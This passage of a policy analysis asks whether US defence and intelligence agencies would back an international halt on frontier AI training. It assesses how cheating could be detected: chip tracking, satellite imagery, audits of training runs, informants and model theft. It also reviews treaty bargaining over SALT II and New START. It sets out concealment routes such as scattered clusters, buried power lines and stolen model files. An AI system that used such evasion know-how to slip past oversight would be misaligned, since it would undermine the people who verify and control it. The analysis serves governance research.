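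Better defences are the most serious alternative to a halt, because they address the same evidence and require the agencies to give up much less. They also bring the agencies new money and staff, and they don't depend on China's cooperation. Isolated test networks and systems that monitor AI agents for misbehaviour might well have prevented the 2026 incidents.

The case for a halt needs a reason to think that defences will eventually fail. Scher and colleagues argue that attackers may gain a dangerous ability well before defenders have protected everything it threatens, and that some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may always be easier to launch than to stop. The chiefs could find this persuasive without being certain of it, since they routinely plan for unlikely disasters. But they would probably want to see defences fail first, and a failure bad enough to convince them might come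 too late for a treaty.

### Why a narrow halt would meet less resistance

The agencies would find a halt much easier to accept if it stopped the training of more capable models but left existing and specialised systems alone. The military already uses many of those systems. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude in its operation against Iran, through the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command told a congressional committee that AI "bots" in that war rewrote top-secret intelligence at a lower classification within seconds so that drone operators could use it. An Army corps has used AI to direct artillery as efficiently as the best recent American unit, with 2,000 fewer people.

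If a treaty took away AI tools that troops already use, officers could tell senators precisely what their troops would lose and perhaps who would have died without those tools. But a treaty that only prevented the next generation of models would require officers to describe the value of something no unit had ever used. Their testimony would be weaker, particularly since they are already cautious about trusting current models.

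Earlier treaties suggest that this difference matters to the chiefs. They were more willing to give up future bombs in the 1963 test ban than to give up landmines that were already in their war plans.

A narrow halt is also compatible with what some military officials say they want from AI. Melissa Johnson, who runs purchasing for US Special Operations Command, told AP that AI should relieve troops of routine mental work and support their judgement without replacing it. Existing models can do much of this. An official with her priorities could support limits on AGI and still ask Congress for more money for AI.

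But the exemptions would weaken the treaty. The models behind the 2026 incidents already exist, so a halt that let agencies and companies keep running them would not prevent another break-in. Developers can also build a specialised system from a general one. Negotiators would therefore have to decide how much retraining turns a permitted tool into a prohibited model, and both the Pentagon and the Chinese army would want a loose limit.

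A long halt could lose some of the support that the exemptions gained. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades, until alignment researchers have years of proven success. A general might accept being limited to today's models for five years but refuse to promise that his successors could fight a war in 2050 with them. Scher and colleagues say a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they aren't confident it would be enough. They also list the loss of the American technological lead as a drawback of their plan, and opponents would quote this at a hearing.

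The exemption for existing models also becomes harder to offer the longer governments wait. Scher and colleagues designed their draft treaty to control training because they assumed that nobody had yet built a model whose use alone could cause a catastrophe. They say that once such a model exists, a treaty must also restrict how people run models. The NSA would then have to give up a system it was already using.

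## Whether US intelligence could detect a breach of an AI halt

The intelligence agencies would have to tell the Senate how well they could monitor a halt, whatever their leaders thought of it. If they answered honestly, they would probably say that they would find a hidden project with 100,000 chips, might find one with 10,000, and would probably miss one with a few hundred. They would also have to estimate how much a small project could achieve, which is harder to judge.

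Monitoring a halt involves two tasks. The first is to check that the chips in declared data centres are doing what the operator says, which verifiers do on site with the other government's permission. The second is to establish that there are no undeclared chips anywhere else. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that a government trying to cheat will do so wherever verification is weaker. Excellent monitoring of declared sites is therefore of little use if hidden ones are easy to build.

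Much of the other detailed work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt. Its researchers acknowledge the weaknesses of their methods, but a senator would still want a sceptic to review those methods.

### Chip production and existing stocks

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres. A covert data centre may be hard to spot, and new methods allow training to be split across several sites. But the supply of chips depends on very few companies. Scher and Thiergart put the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of the most advanced AI processors at about 90 per cent. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto the chips, and two or three firms dominate the market for the fast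 memory they need.

Under the draft agreement, monitors would track each new chip from fabrication to installation in a declared facility. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, because otherwise a government could report good chips as scrap and keep them.

These rules would work well for chips made in Taiwan, where the makers have strong reasons to cooperate with Washington. China has its own growing chip industry, and its government could divert part of a factory's output or run an undeclared production line. US agencies could look for purchases of specialised equipment and recruit informants in the industry, but they would still know less about a Chinese factory than about a Taiwanese one.

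Chips already in China are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought in between 100,000 and a million H100s. That is an uncertainty of 900,000 chips, and a serious hidden project might need only 10,000. By comparison, the senators who argued in 1988 over whether Moscow had declared all its SS-20s were disputing a few hundred missiles.

The draft gives each country 120 days to register its clusters, and a government that meant to cheat would probably leave some chips off the list then. Sales records could reveal the omission if the chips came through ordinary dealers, but smuggled chips may have no reliable records. The agencies would be much better able to detect missing chips if they had started counting before the treaty. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended in a 2026 report that the agencies find out now where foreign competitors keep large numbers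 of chips and what they use them for. It compares this to how US intelligence tracks nuclear material to support international inspectors.

Location checks on chips might eventually help with the count. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. But the chip would identify itself with a secret key stored in its circuits, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the answers from somewhere else. Existing chips would also need a software update to report their location, and their owners could decline to install it.

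### Large data centres

Satellites and other national technical means are most useful for finding large data centres. AI chips use a lot of electricity and turn it into heat, so a big site needs substations, transmission lines and cooling equipment that show up in ordinary and infrared images. Scher and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 H100s easy to find and one with 10,000 probably still fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

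In their assessment, satellites are very useful for international checks on clusters of about 10,000 chips or more, but only somewhat useful at 1,000. Monitoring electricity use stops helping at about the same point. To find smaller clusters, the agencies would depend on sales records, informants, on-site inspections and knowledge of the black market.

A government could hide even a fairly large site inside another facility that uses a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to aluminium smelters. It could bury the power lines, although satellites might see the digging. It could also spread the chips out. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could train a large model together, and 20 of them would equal one site of 100,000. The draft treaty bans research on this kind of training, but a government already breaking the treaty would be unlikely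 to obey that ban.

Satellite images can only indicate where to look, so inspectors then have to go inside. The draft allows "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, up to 20 a year in each country. The host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime.

But these inspections need the agreement of the whole governing council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. China could therefore veto an inspection of a site in China. It could also reject individual inspectors. I think this is the worst flaw in the draft's monitoring provisions, and a hostile senator could easily explain it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, though no country has yet requested one. Washington would learn something from a Chinese veto, but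 the agencies would be left with a suspicion they couldn't confirm.

The draft handles concealment better. Like earlier arms treaties, it forbids deliberate measures to hide activity from national technical means. That ban would count in the treaty's favor in the secretary of state's verification report to Congress.

### Training runs at declared sites

The main task inside a declared data centre is to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one, which the halt would allow. Anyone planning a training run above 10²² operations would first have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

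An operator could get approval for one run and then do a different one. Limiting the cables between chips is a fairly simple way to prevent this. With current methods, chips training a model together must exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could serve a model to customers but would be of little use in a large training run. They think this needs only minor changes to existing equipment, plus physical access to check that nobody adds cables. The limit would no longer work if a new training method required chips to exchange much less data.

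Baker and colleagues describe three more sophisticated approaches:

- **Features inside the chips** could keep a secure record of the work each chip had done. They would give the clearest view, but each side would have to trust chips that the other might have tampered with, and older chips might need replacing.
- **Taps on the network** could copy the data passing between chips and check it against the operator's declaration. Engineers could fit some versions to existing chips, though the strongest would need new hardware.
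- **Power meters and similar sensors** could estimate how much work a site had done in total. Verifiers would then rerun a sample of the declared jobs on a computer that both sides trusted, to see whether the results matched.

The last approach works like an audit. The operator accounts for the use of every chip, and the verifiers check whether the hours they can't confirm would be enough for a prohibited run. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run at the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would take about 694,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so if the verifiers could not account for a tenth of them, the operator could have broken the limit without their knowing. A run 500 times as large would be much harder to hide this way, because even with 100,000 chips, an operator using a tenth of the chip-hours would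 need four years to complete it.

None of these three approaches is ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheater could get around all of them until engineers make substantial progress. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring device in less than two years. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on security mechanisms inside chips and still expected the best versions to take two to five years. IFP reported in 2026 that the technology remained immature and that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world were working on it.

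Inspectors can already count chips, install cameras and examine cables, which partly makes up for missing technology. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the draft would require the operator to switch them off, which is fairly easy to verify. But switching them off would also stop permitted uses of AI, perhaps including some that the Pentagon relied on.

IFP wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop better tools. A good precedent is Project Vela, which the agency, then called ARPA, began in order to detect Soviet nuclear tests. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs asked for better detection as one of their safeguards, and they could do the same for AI.

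### Research

The limits on research are the hardest part of the treaty to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites a study of the new methods used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The draft would even allow people to own one without declaring it, because the limit is 16 H100s.

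The agencies would have to watch people instead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and people in the field commonly think only a few hundred of them are critical to the best models. That group is small enough for an intelligence service to notice if some of those researchers leave their jobs and stop publishing. The draft would add interviews, auditors inside high-risk companies, and asylum for informants and their families.

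Scher also suggests paying informants, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does. It has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 to people who reported financial wrongdoing. Some researchers might come forward without money because they fear the technology they are working on. But a Chinese scientist who exposed a secret state project would be taking a much greater risk than an American banker. The draft also lets a researcher's own government oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct, which would put a Chinese official in the room when an American inspector asked about secret Chinese work. American researchers would likewise be questioned in front of an American official.

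A secret team would still struggle to turn its ideas into a better model. Many methods that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so the team would eventually need more chips, and a larger number of chips would be easier to detect. The team might try to use a large declared data centre, but inspectors reviewing the code there could spot an unfamiliar method. Most researchers would also obey the law. Scher guesses, very informally, that a ban would cut worldwide effort on frontier research to 1–10 per cent of its previous level.

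The agencies would lose most of these advantages if AI models could do the research themselves. A project run by a few officials and thousands of copies of a model would have hardly any scientists to recruit or interview. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research could be fully automated by 2028. If that happened before a halt, the agencies would need to find the chips running the models, and Scher already considers secret chips the hardest thing to detect.

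### Stolen and copied models

During a halt, a government could get a better model by stealing one instead of training it. A finished model is a file, and copying it leaves the original in place, so the victim might discover the intrusion later or never. American companies would be obvious targets while their models were ahead.

National technical means are little help once a thief has a copy of a model. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so there may be no unusual building or power line to photograph. The National Security Agency might intercept a discussion of the theft or recognise the stolen model's work in a later cyberattack, or an informant might report the theft. Inspectors could in principle check which models a declared data centre was running, but the thief would keep the stolen one elsewhere.

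Preventing theft is therefore more promising than detecting it. Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep a model in its data centre, which monitors could then watch closely. Scher doubts that companies can currently keep out a well-resourced state. IFP wants the FBI, the NSA and the CIA to work with AI companies against foreign spies. It also wants the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to help set security standards for model files.

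Developers have published many models for anyone to download, and Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty could stop people from using them. Their draft treaty is meant only to prevent major improvements to these models, by capping further training at 10²³ operations. Sixteen undeclared chips could reach that cap in about six months at the speed assumed above. A government could also train its own model on answers from a better one, and the agencies might detect this if the better model's owner noticed a suspicious number of queries.

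### A hidden cluster

How long a secret training run would take depends mostly on the number of chips. The calculation below assumes that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second without interruption and draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. It also assumes that a dangerous model needs 5 × 10²⁶ operations today, about 125 times what Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1, though nobody knows how much computation such a model would take. The third column of times assumes that a secret team has improved its methods threefold a year for two years, so it needs only a ninth as much computation.

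| Hidden chips | Power | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ now | Run at the draft's ceiling, 10²⁴ | Equivalent of 5 × 10²⁶ after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 145 days | 7 hours | 16 days |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 4 years | 3 days | 160 days |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 40 years | 29 days | 4.4 years |
| 100 | 150 kW | 400 years | 290 days | 44 years |
| 16 | 24 kW | 2,500 years | 5 years | 275 years |

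With today's methods, a government that wanted the large model within a few months would need about 100,000 chips, which would use as much electricity as about 125,000 American homes. The agencies would very probably find them. With 10,000 chips, the run would take four years, giving the agencies a long time to discover it.

After two years of secret progress on its methods, a team with 10,000 chips would need only 160 days for the training run, or about two years and five months in total. It could finish slightly sooner, in about 27 months, by working on its methods for 16 months and then training for 11. During the research phase, it might not need to switch on most of its chips, so satellites would have less heat and power use to detect. The agencies could have less than a year to detect the whole cluster running.

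The threefold rate probably overstates how fast a cheat could progress. It matches the trend Scher and colleagues cite for a worldwide industry that shared many of its ideas, while a secret team would be much smaller and would have to find improvements on its own. But a secret team could get lucky and find a single invention that brings a large gain. The transformer design behind most current language models was worth a sevenfold saving by itself, or nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

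The times in the table also depend on the assumed chip speed. Scher and colleagues use about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which assumes a faster and less precise kind of arithmetic. At that speed, every time in the table would fall by a factor of 2.5, and 10,000 chips would finish the large run in about 19 months without any new methods. Sixteen chips would reach the 10²² threshold for monitoring in about a week, compared with 18 days at the speed used in the table.

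A hundred hidden chips could exceed the draft treaty's main limit on training in under ten months while using about as much electricity as 125 homes, and American intelligence would have little chance of noticing. The agencies would therefore have to tell the Senate that they had low confidence in their ability to detect violations of that limit.

At first such a violation would gain the violator very little, because anyone can already download DeepSeek-R1, which is over the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit well below the level they consider dangerous, partly to allow for better training methods. If methods improved threefold a year, it would take more than five and a half years before a run of 10²⁴ operations could match one of 5 × 10²⁶ today. Until then, the agencies could miss many small breaches and still meet the Cold War test of catching a significant one in time to respond,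 though opponents would still quote the low-confidence finding.

### What the gaps would mean

Supporters and critics can agree on all these numbers and still disagree about the treaty. Critics worry most about the small chance of missing a large project, because a few extra missiles would not have changed the nuclear balance, but one secret superintelligence might permanently change who held power, or whether anybody did. Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They write that nobody can be allowed to build one "even once", which is a demanding standard for any intelligence agency. Those who expect China to cheat would add that Beijing would plan its project around whatever detection methods the treaty used.

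Proponents reply that a project large enough to matter would leave many kinds of evidence, because it would need chips, electricity, builders, cooling engineers, researchers and guards. Baker and colleagues count six largely independent ways of checking compliance: the three technical approaches, plus informants, interviews and ordinary intelligence work. A violator would have to defeat all of them for years without knowing which ones had already failed.

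Some invented figures show how much this argument depends on the size of the project. Suppose four methods each have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a secret programme in any year, and that each succeeds or fails independently. The chance that at least one succeeds within two years is 94 per cent. If the government instead builds a smaller project on a military base, with a loyal staff and smuggled chips, and this reduces each method's chance to 5 per cent, the chance of exposure over two years falls to 34 per cent.

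The second case is more worrying because the same precautions can defeat several methods at once. A closed base keeps out inspectors and makes informants harder to recruit. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well informants, interviews and intelligence work would perform, and these are the only methods of the six that are close to ready. Several methods are still better than one, but an analyst should not multiply their success rates as though they were independent.

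I find the proponents more convincing about a project with 100,000 chips, and the critics more convincing about one with 1,000. At 10,000, the answer depends on how quickly a secret team could improve its methods, which satellites can't measure. Scher, who helped write the draft agreement, is unsure how easily countries could verify limits on research and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism.

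### A sample estimate

The ratings below are the author's judgement, not any agency's. They assume the draft is in force as written, the Chinese government is deliberately cheating, and US agencies had about a year to prepare. "High" means the agencies would very probably detect the activity within a year of its start, "moderate" means they probably would, and "low" means they could easily miss it.

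| Activity to detect | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion of new chips made outside China | High | Few makers, most of them in friendly countries |
| Diversion of new chips made in China | Moderate | Specialised equipment is traceable, but the government controls access |
| Undeclared chips already in China | Low | Nobody has a reliable starting count |
| A hidden site with 100,000 chips | High | Visible power supply, heat and construction |
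| A hidden site with 10,000 chips | Moderate | Probably visible, but China could veto an inspection |
| 10,000 chips spread over many sites | Low | Each site looks ordinary from above |
| A run of 5 × 10²⁶ at a declared site | High | It would occupy too many chips for too long |
| A run just above 10²⁴ at a declared site | Moderate | It could fit within the gaps in the accounts |
| Banned research at a declared company | Moderate | Auditors and employees could report it |
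| Banned research by a small secret team | Low | It needs few people and perhaps eight chips |
| Theft or secret use of an existing model | Low | Copying a file leaves little physical evidence |

The high rating for declared sites depends on inspectors staying there, because the devices that might replace them don't exist yet. The rating would also fall if better training methods made much smaller runs dangerous.

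Negotiators could improve some of the other ratings. If they removed the veto on challenge inspections, the agencies could act on a good lead, and I would have more confidence about sites with 10,000 chips. A serious count of Chinese chips, started years before the treaty, might raise the rating for existing stocks from low to moderate. The ratings for theft and for small research teams would probably stay low. A treaty could better protect a scientist who reported a secret laboratory, but the agencies would still have to wait for one to come forward.

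## What agency support has cost, and what it could cost for a halt

Agencies that had to give the Senate so many low ratings would probably want something in return for supporting the treaty. Presidents have won support for earlier arms treaties by agreeing to weapons programmes, bigger defence budgets and changes to the text. Kreps and colleagues use the term "ratification premium" for the extra defence effort a president concedes to win the vote. Their mathematical model explains who has to concede it, and why senators can learn something from an endorsement they know the president won through concessions.

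### How a bought endorsement can reassure senators

The model has three American players. A president negotiates a treaty with a rival country. A pivotal senator casts the vote that decides whether it reaches two-thirds. An endorser, who is a senator specialising in defence, can recommend it to colleagues. The players differ in how hawkish they are. If the United States spends a share *m* of its resources on the military and the rival spends a share *f*, each player values the result at:

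(1 − *m*) + γ × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

The first term is what the country has left for everything else. The fraction is its share of the two countries' combined military effort. This share represents how well the country does in their disputes. The weight γ (gamma) is large for hawks and small for doves.

The game then runs in five steps:

1. Chance determines whether the rival will carry out its side of the treaty or keep its weapons.
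2. The president and the endorser find out which. The pivotal senator does not.
3. The president proposes a level of American cuts, and the rival accepts if they are deep enough.
4. The endorser supports the treaty or declines to.
5. The pivotal senator approves or rejects it.

The difficulty is that doves may want to cut military spending even if the rival doesn't. Suppose the United States spends 15 per cent of its resources on the military and the rival spends 8 per cent. If the United States cuts to 13 per cent and the rival cuts nothing, the American share of the combined effort falls from about 65 to 62 per cent. Anyone whose γ is below about 0.6 would still want the cut, because the savings matter more to them than the lost share. A dovish president might therefore sign a treaty he knew the rival would break, so his signature doesn't show that the treaty is safe. The pivotal senator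 has to reject some of his treaties, including some good ones, to discourage him from signing bad ones.

The endorser can settle the doubt, because she would never want cuts that the rival did not match. But she may refuse to endorse a safe treaty that cuts more deeply than she likes. The president can propose smaller cuts that she will accept, propose deeper ones and risk losing, or offer her something in exchange for her endorsement.

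In the appendix to their article, Kreps and colleagues work out the lowest price the senator would accept. It covers what she would lose by having the treaty rather than no treaty, plus any political benefit she would get from denying the president a victory. She loses more if the rival will cheat, so the president always has to pay more for an unsafe treaty than for a safe one with the same cuts. The difference equals the value she puts on the rival's cuts.

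To take invented figures, a senator might want $20 billion of extra defence spending to endorse a safe treaty and $60 billion to endorse an unsafe one. If she accepts $20 billion, other senators can infer that the treaty is safe. If the president pays $60 billion, they can't infer this and in the model they vote no, so a payment can be too large to win their votes.

A president can also win over the endorser with smaller concessions than the pivotal senator would require. The senator doesn't know whether the rival will cheat, so a president with a good treaty would have to offer more than a president with a bad one would be willing to offer. An informed endorser doesn't need that extra proof. The bargain moves the treaty toward what the endorser wants, to the cuts that a president halfway between the actual president and the endorser in hawkishness would have chosen.

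This reasoning depends on assumptions that have not always held for real treaties. It assumes that senators can see the payment, that the treaty and the payment take effect together or not at all, and that the rival does not respond to what the president promises at home. Kreps and colleagues note that if the rival could insist on limits to military activity outside the treaty, the president might have nothing left to offer. Moscow does not seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama promised.

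A Chinese leader would probably not have to make the same kind of extra concessions to win support at home. Goldfien argued in *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025) that hawks are better placed to make peace only where leaders answer to voters. In both of his cases, the end of the Cold War and the peace between Egypt and Israel, an elected hawk reached an agreement with an unelected dove, who could make concessions without first winning over the public. If that holds for AI, most of the domestic bargaining over a halt would take place in Washington.

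### The chiefs as endorsers

Kreps and colleagues leave the Joint Chiefs out of their model and study the concessions presidents make beyond any the chiefs have already received. This subsection extends their model by treating the chiefs as the endorser. The chiefs fit that role because they have classified information and care more about military strength than most senators do. But a president can dismiss them and can make concessions to them in private.

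A senator's wish to deny the president a victory raises her price for safe and unsafe treaties by the same amount, while an officer's fear of dismissal lowers both prices. Suppose the chairman's prices would also have been $20 billion for a safe treaty and $60 billion for an unsafe one, but he would accept $30 billion less to keep his job. He would then endorse a safe treaty for nothing and still demand $30 billion for an unsafe one, so his support would remain informative. If keeping his job were worth $60 billion to him, he would endorse either treaty for nothing. Senators can't measure how much he values his job, so they can't tell from a free endorsement whether the treaty is safe.

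Private concessions cause a similar problem. In 1979 an anonymous Pentagon official wrote that the chiefs' support for SALT II came from "a silent bargaining process with the Administration", according to Kreps and colleagues. Senators who don't know what the chiefs received can't judge whether the concessions were small enough for the chiefs' support to be reassuring. The 1963 safeguards were easier to judge because the chiefs wrote them down and Kennedy confirmed them in a letter to Senate leaders.

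Some concessions also require a president to give up almost nothing, because he already wants the weapons the chiefs are asking for. Just before the SALT I agreements of 1972, Defence Secretary Laird and the chiefs demanded new weapons, and Nixon agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. He had already asked Congress for more Trident money, and Kissinger later said that these were steps the administration was "determined to do anyway". A dovish president making the same concession would have to accept weapons he would rather not have.

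### Carter's offers for SALT II

President Carter set the elimination of nuclear weapons as a goal in his inaugural address and then cancelled the B-1 bomber. By the time the SALT II hearings began in 1979, his concessions had gained the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but he still lacked the Senate votes to approve the treaty. Madeleine Albright, then on the National Security Council staff, had calculated after the 1978 elections that he needed to win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators.

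Kreps and colleagues describe Jimmy Carter's search for a hawkish senator who could persuade others to support the SALT II treaty. His administration had let a protégé of the Democratic hawk Henry Jackson represent the chiefs at the talks, but Jackson still compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader, came out against it in June.

That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat with a reputation for military expertise. In late July he said he would support the treaty in return for a substantially larger defence budget. On 2 August he and two colleagues asked for real increases of at least 4 to 5 per cent, which was more than the chiefs had wanted and more than the 3 per cent Carter had requested. Carter resisted for months, partly because of inflation and partly because he risked losing senators on the left, three of whom had already urged him not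 to expand weapons that the treaty didn't cover.

On 12 December, Carter conceded most of what had been demanded of him. He announced in *United States Defense Policy Remarks to Members of the Business Council* (1979) that he would ask for more than $157 billion in defence funding for fiscal year 1981, a real increase of more than 5 per cent on his previous request. Annual increases would average more than 4½ per cent over five years.

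Compared with continued growth of 3 per cent, an average of 4½ per cent would have added roughly $37 billion over the five years, in 1981 prices. That figure is the author's calculation and may overstate the offer. The new rates applied to funding authority, which lets the Pentagon commit money it may spend years later. Carter said actual spending in 1981 would grow by more than 3 per cent, as it had in the two previous years.

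Five days later Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to Carter about the treaty. In his reply, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* (1979), Carter thanked them for commending the defence programme and acknowledged their concerns about the treaty's terms and the military balance. They evidently liked the programme, but it had not yet secured their votes for the treaty.

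Soviet troops then entered Afghanistan. On 3 January 1980 the White House (1980) said that Carter still favoured ratification but had asked the Senate's majority leader to delay the debate. Writers often mistakenly call this request a withdrawal.

It is unclear whether the bargain would otherwise have worked. The Foreign Relations Committee had approved the treaty in November by 9 votes to 6, short of the two-thirds it needed on the floor. The political scientist Dan Caldwell, whom Kreps and colleagues cite, thinks the Senate would have approved it in mid to late August. A January 1980 press report in the CIA archive shows that people in Washington already disagreed about whether the treaty had been moribund before the invasion.

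It is also unclear how much of the new spending was agreed to win support for the treaty. Carter later said that Nunn had used SALT II to extract promises of higher defence spending, but Time's *Getting Tougher* reported that his main motive was keeping up with the Soviets. An administration speech earlier in 1979, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, said that the country would need all the planned increases even without SALT. Carter also kept his promise after shelving the treaty, and his message in Teaching American History's *State of the Union Address Part I* proposes a real increase of 20 per cent over five years.

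In the model, the endorser gets nothing if the treaty fails. But the defence hawks of 1979 kept the larger budget and never had to vote on the treaty. A president who offers the agencies money for a halt should expect them to keep it even if the treaty collapses, because few senators would then vote to cancel cyber defences.

### Obama's offers for New START

Obama also wanted a world without nuclear weapons, and he needed at least nine Republican votes for New START in 2010. Michael McFaul, who advised him on Russia, told Kreps and colleagues that legislators "did not trust that Obama had made the best, smartest deal he could".

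The chiefs got much of what they wanted in the treaty itself. Russia had called for a ban on long-range missiles with conventional warheads, which the Pentagon wanted for striking distant targets quickly. According to The Washington Times, Mullen wrote in December 2010 that the chiefs had watched this issue closely. They rejected a ban but agreed to count such warheads under the treaty's limits. American negotiators also told the Russians that certain new gliding weapons would not count toward those limits. Mullen was confident that the treaty did not restrict missile defence.

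He wrote that letter on the day John Kerry, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, requested it, which suggests the chiefs had settled their position long before. In May, Mullen had also linked the treaty to money. Garamone reported that Mullen called it a meaningful step when "coupled with" investment in ageing nuclear facilities and in extending the life of warheads.

The Obama administration negotiated over money mostly with senators. Kreps and colleagues report that Obama promised $80 billion for nuclear modernisation when he submitted the treaty in May, and added $4.1 billion in November, after Republican gains in the midterm elections. They put the total at $85 billion over ten years. The administration was mainly trying to win over Jon Kyl, who had organised the defeat of the test ban in 1999. Officials communicated with him at least 30 times, but he withdrew his support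 in November.

Obama left the offer in place and found another Republican to endorse the treaty, Bob Corker of Tennessee. Former Republican secretaries of state and General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, also helped. The Senate approved the treaty 71 to 26. With 97 senators voting, it needed 65 votes, so it would have failed if seven supporters had voted no.

George W. Bush had committed no comparable sum to win support for the Moscow Treaty, although by some counts it made deeper cuts. Kreps and colleagues attribute the difference to Obama's dovishness. But Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008, New START contained new inspection rules that senators could criticise, and Democrats and Republicans had moved further apart. Obama accepted that the weapons needed modernising, so only part of the $85 billion was a concession. Still, he said the sum was more than he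 would have preferred, and his opponents had little reason to accept less in return for the treaty.

### The 1963 conditions applied to a halt

In both cases the chiefs had decided the treaty was tolerable before the bargaining with senators ended. A halt would first have to meet the chiefs' own conditions. The author's assessment below applies the conditions of August 1963 to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and treats China as the only serious rival.

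**A rival's lead.** The Joint Chiefs of Staff did not want a test ban to lock in a significant Soviet advantage. That concern applies less to a halt, which would preserve an American lead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and the United States still leads under the lower estimates given earlier.

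The chiefs would then ask whether China could catch up lawfully. A Chinese company could narrow the gap by training a permitted model on an American model's answers, but that would probably not put China ahead. Drones and robots are a greater worry, but the treaty would leave the United States free to compete in them. On the public evidence, a halt meets this condition.

**Successful cheating.** The chiefs thought secret Soviet tests would be a minor factor in the overall military balance, but they could not confidently say this about a secret superintelligence. However, America's lead would give it some time. A hidden programme advancing at the industry's normal pace would need seven months just to match the best American model, or nearly six years at a tenth of that pace. A breakthrough, or AI models that could do the research themselves, would shorten both periods.

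Finke proposes a five-year agreement, after which the parties would decide what comes next. This would help with small hidden clusters, which would take longer than five years to become dangerous at the rate of improvement assumed earlier. But a site with 10,000 chips could train a dangerous model in a little over two years, before the term ended. A halt therefore fails this condition unless the agencies are confident they would find such a site, and in the sample estimate they had only moderate confidence.

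**Withdrawal.** With its year's notice, the draft by Scher and colleagues plainly fails a condition that ninety days satisfied in 1963.

Finke recommends a withdrawal notice period of four months, so that signatories could leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the treaty started building a data centre large enough to match them. The fastest frontier data centre to date took about four months to build, and the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale would take twelve. Four months is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements he cites.

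Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. The chiefs would insist on it even then, because they would want to be able to withdraw if China cheated. They might also dislike his requiring "extraordinary events" for withdrawal, since countries can argue about what qualifies. But four months is close enough to ninety days for a halt on his terms to pass.

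**Compensating gains.** In 1963 the Joint Chiefs accepted the test ban treaty's technical drawbacks for its diplomatic benefits. A halt could offer a lower risk of losing control of an AI, less pressure to attack a rival's data centres, and time for the armed forces to learn to use the models they already have. A chairman who thinks loss of control is a fantasy would see little value in these gains, but one who takes the risk seriously could think reducing it more important than anything the chiefs weighed in 1963.

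The Joint Chiefs would also have trouble getting disinterested advice. In 1963 they consulted the State Department, the CIA, and the Atomic Energy Commission and its laboratories. But the people who know most about frontier models work for companies that a halt would stop from building better models, or for organisations that campaign for a halt.

On this reading, the draft meets the condition on the rival's lead but fails the one on withdrawal, which negotiators could fix. The chiefs' verdict would depend on whether the gains from a halt outweighed the danger of cheating. They accepted the same kind of trade-off in 1963, but the danger was much smaller then.

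### A possible package

The president could try to improve these answers with concessions. The table sets out a package that the author based on the objections in earlier sections. No government has proposed it.

| Concession | Objection it answers | Effect on the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Continued use of existing models | Troops and the NSA would lose tools they rely on | Keeps large clusters running, so either side could resume training quickly |
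| Permitted narrow military AI | The United States would fall behind in drones and other specialised systems | Creates a boundary that developers could cross by retraining a model |
| Money for monitoring and cyber defence | The agencies could miss cheating, and a secret model could attack American networks | Strengthens it, though some defensive tools also help attackers |
| Secure custody of spare chips and model files | China could divert chips or steal American models | Strengthens it, but delays an American return to training |
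| A five-year term and four months' notice | The country could be stuck in a bad agreement | Makes it easier for both governments to join and to leave |

Only the money is a ratification premium in the strict sense, because Washington can grant it alone. The other four concessions belong in the treaty, so Beijing would have to accept them, and the Chinese army would benefit from them too. The concessions for New START followed a similar split. The Joint Chiefs protected weapons in the treaty text, while senators bargained for the modernisation budget.

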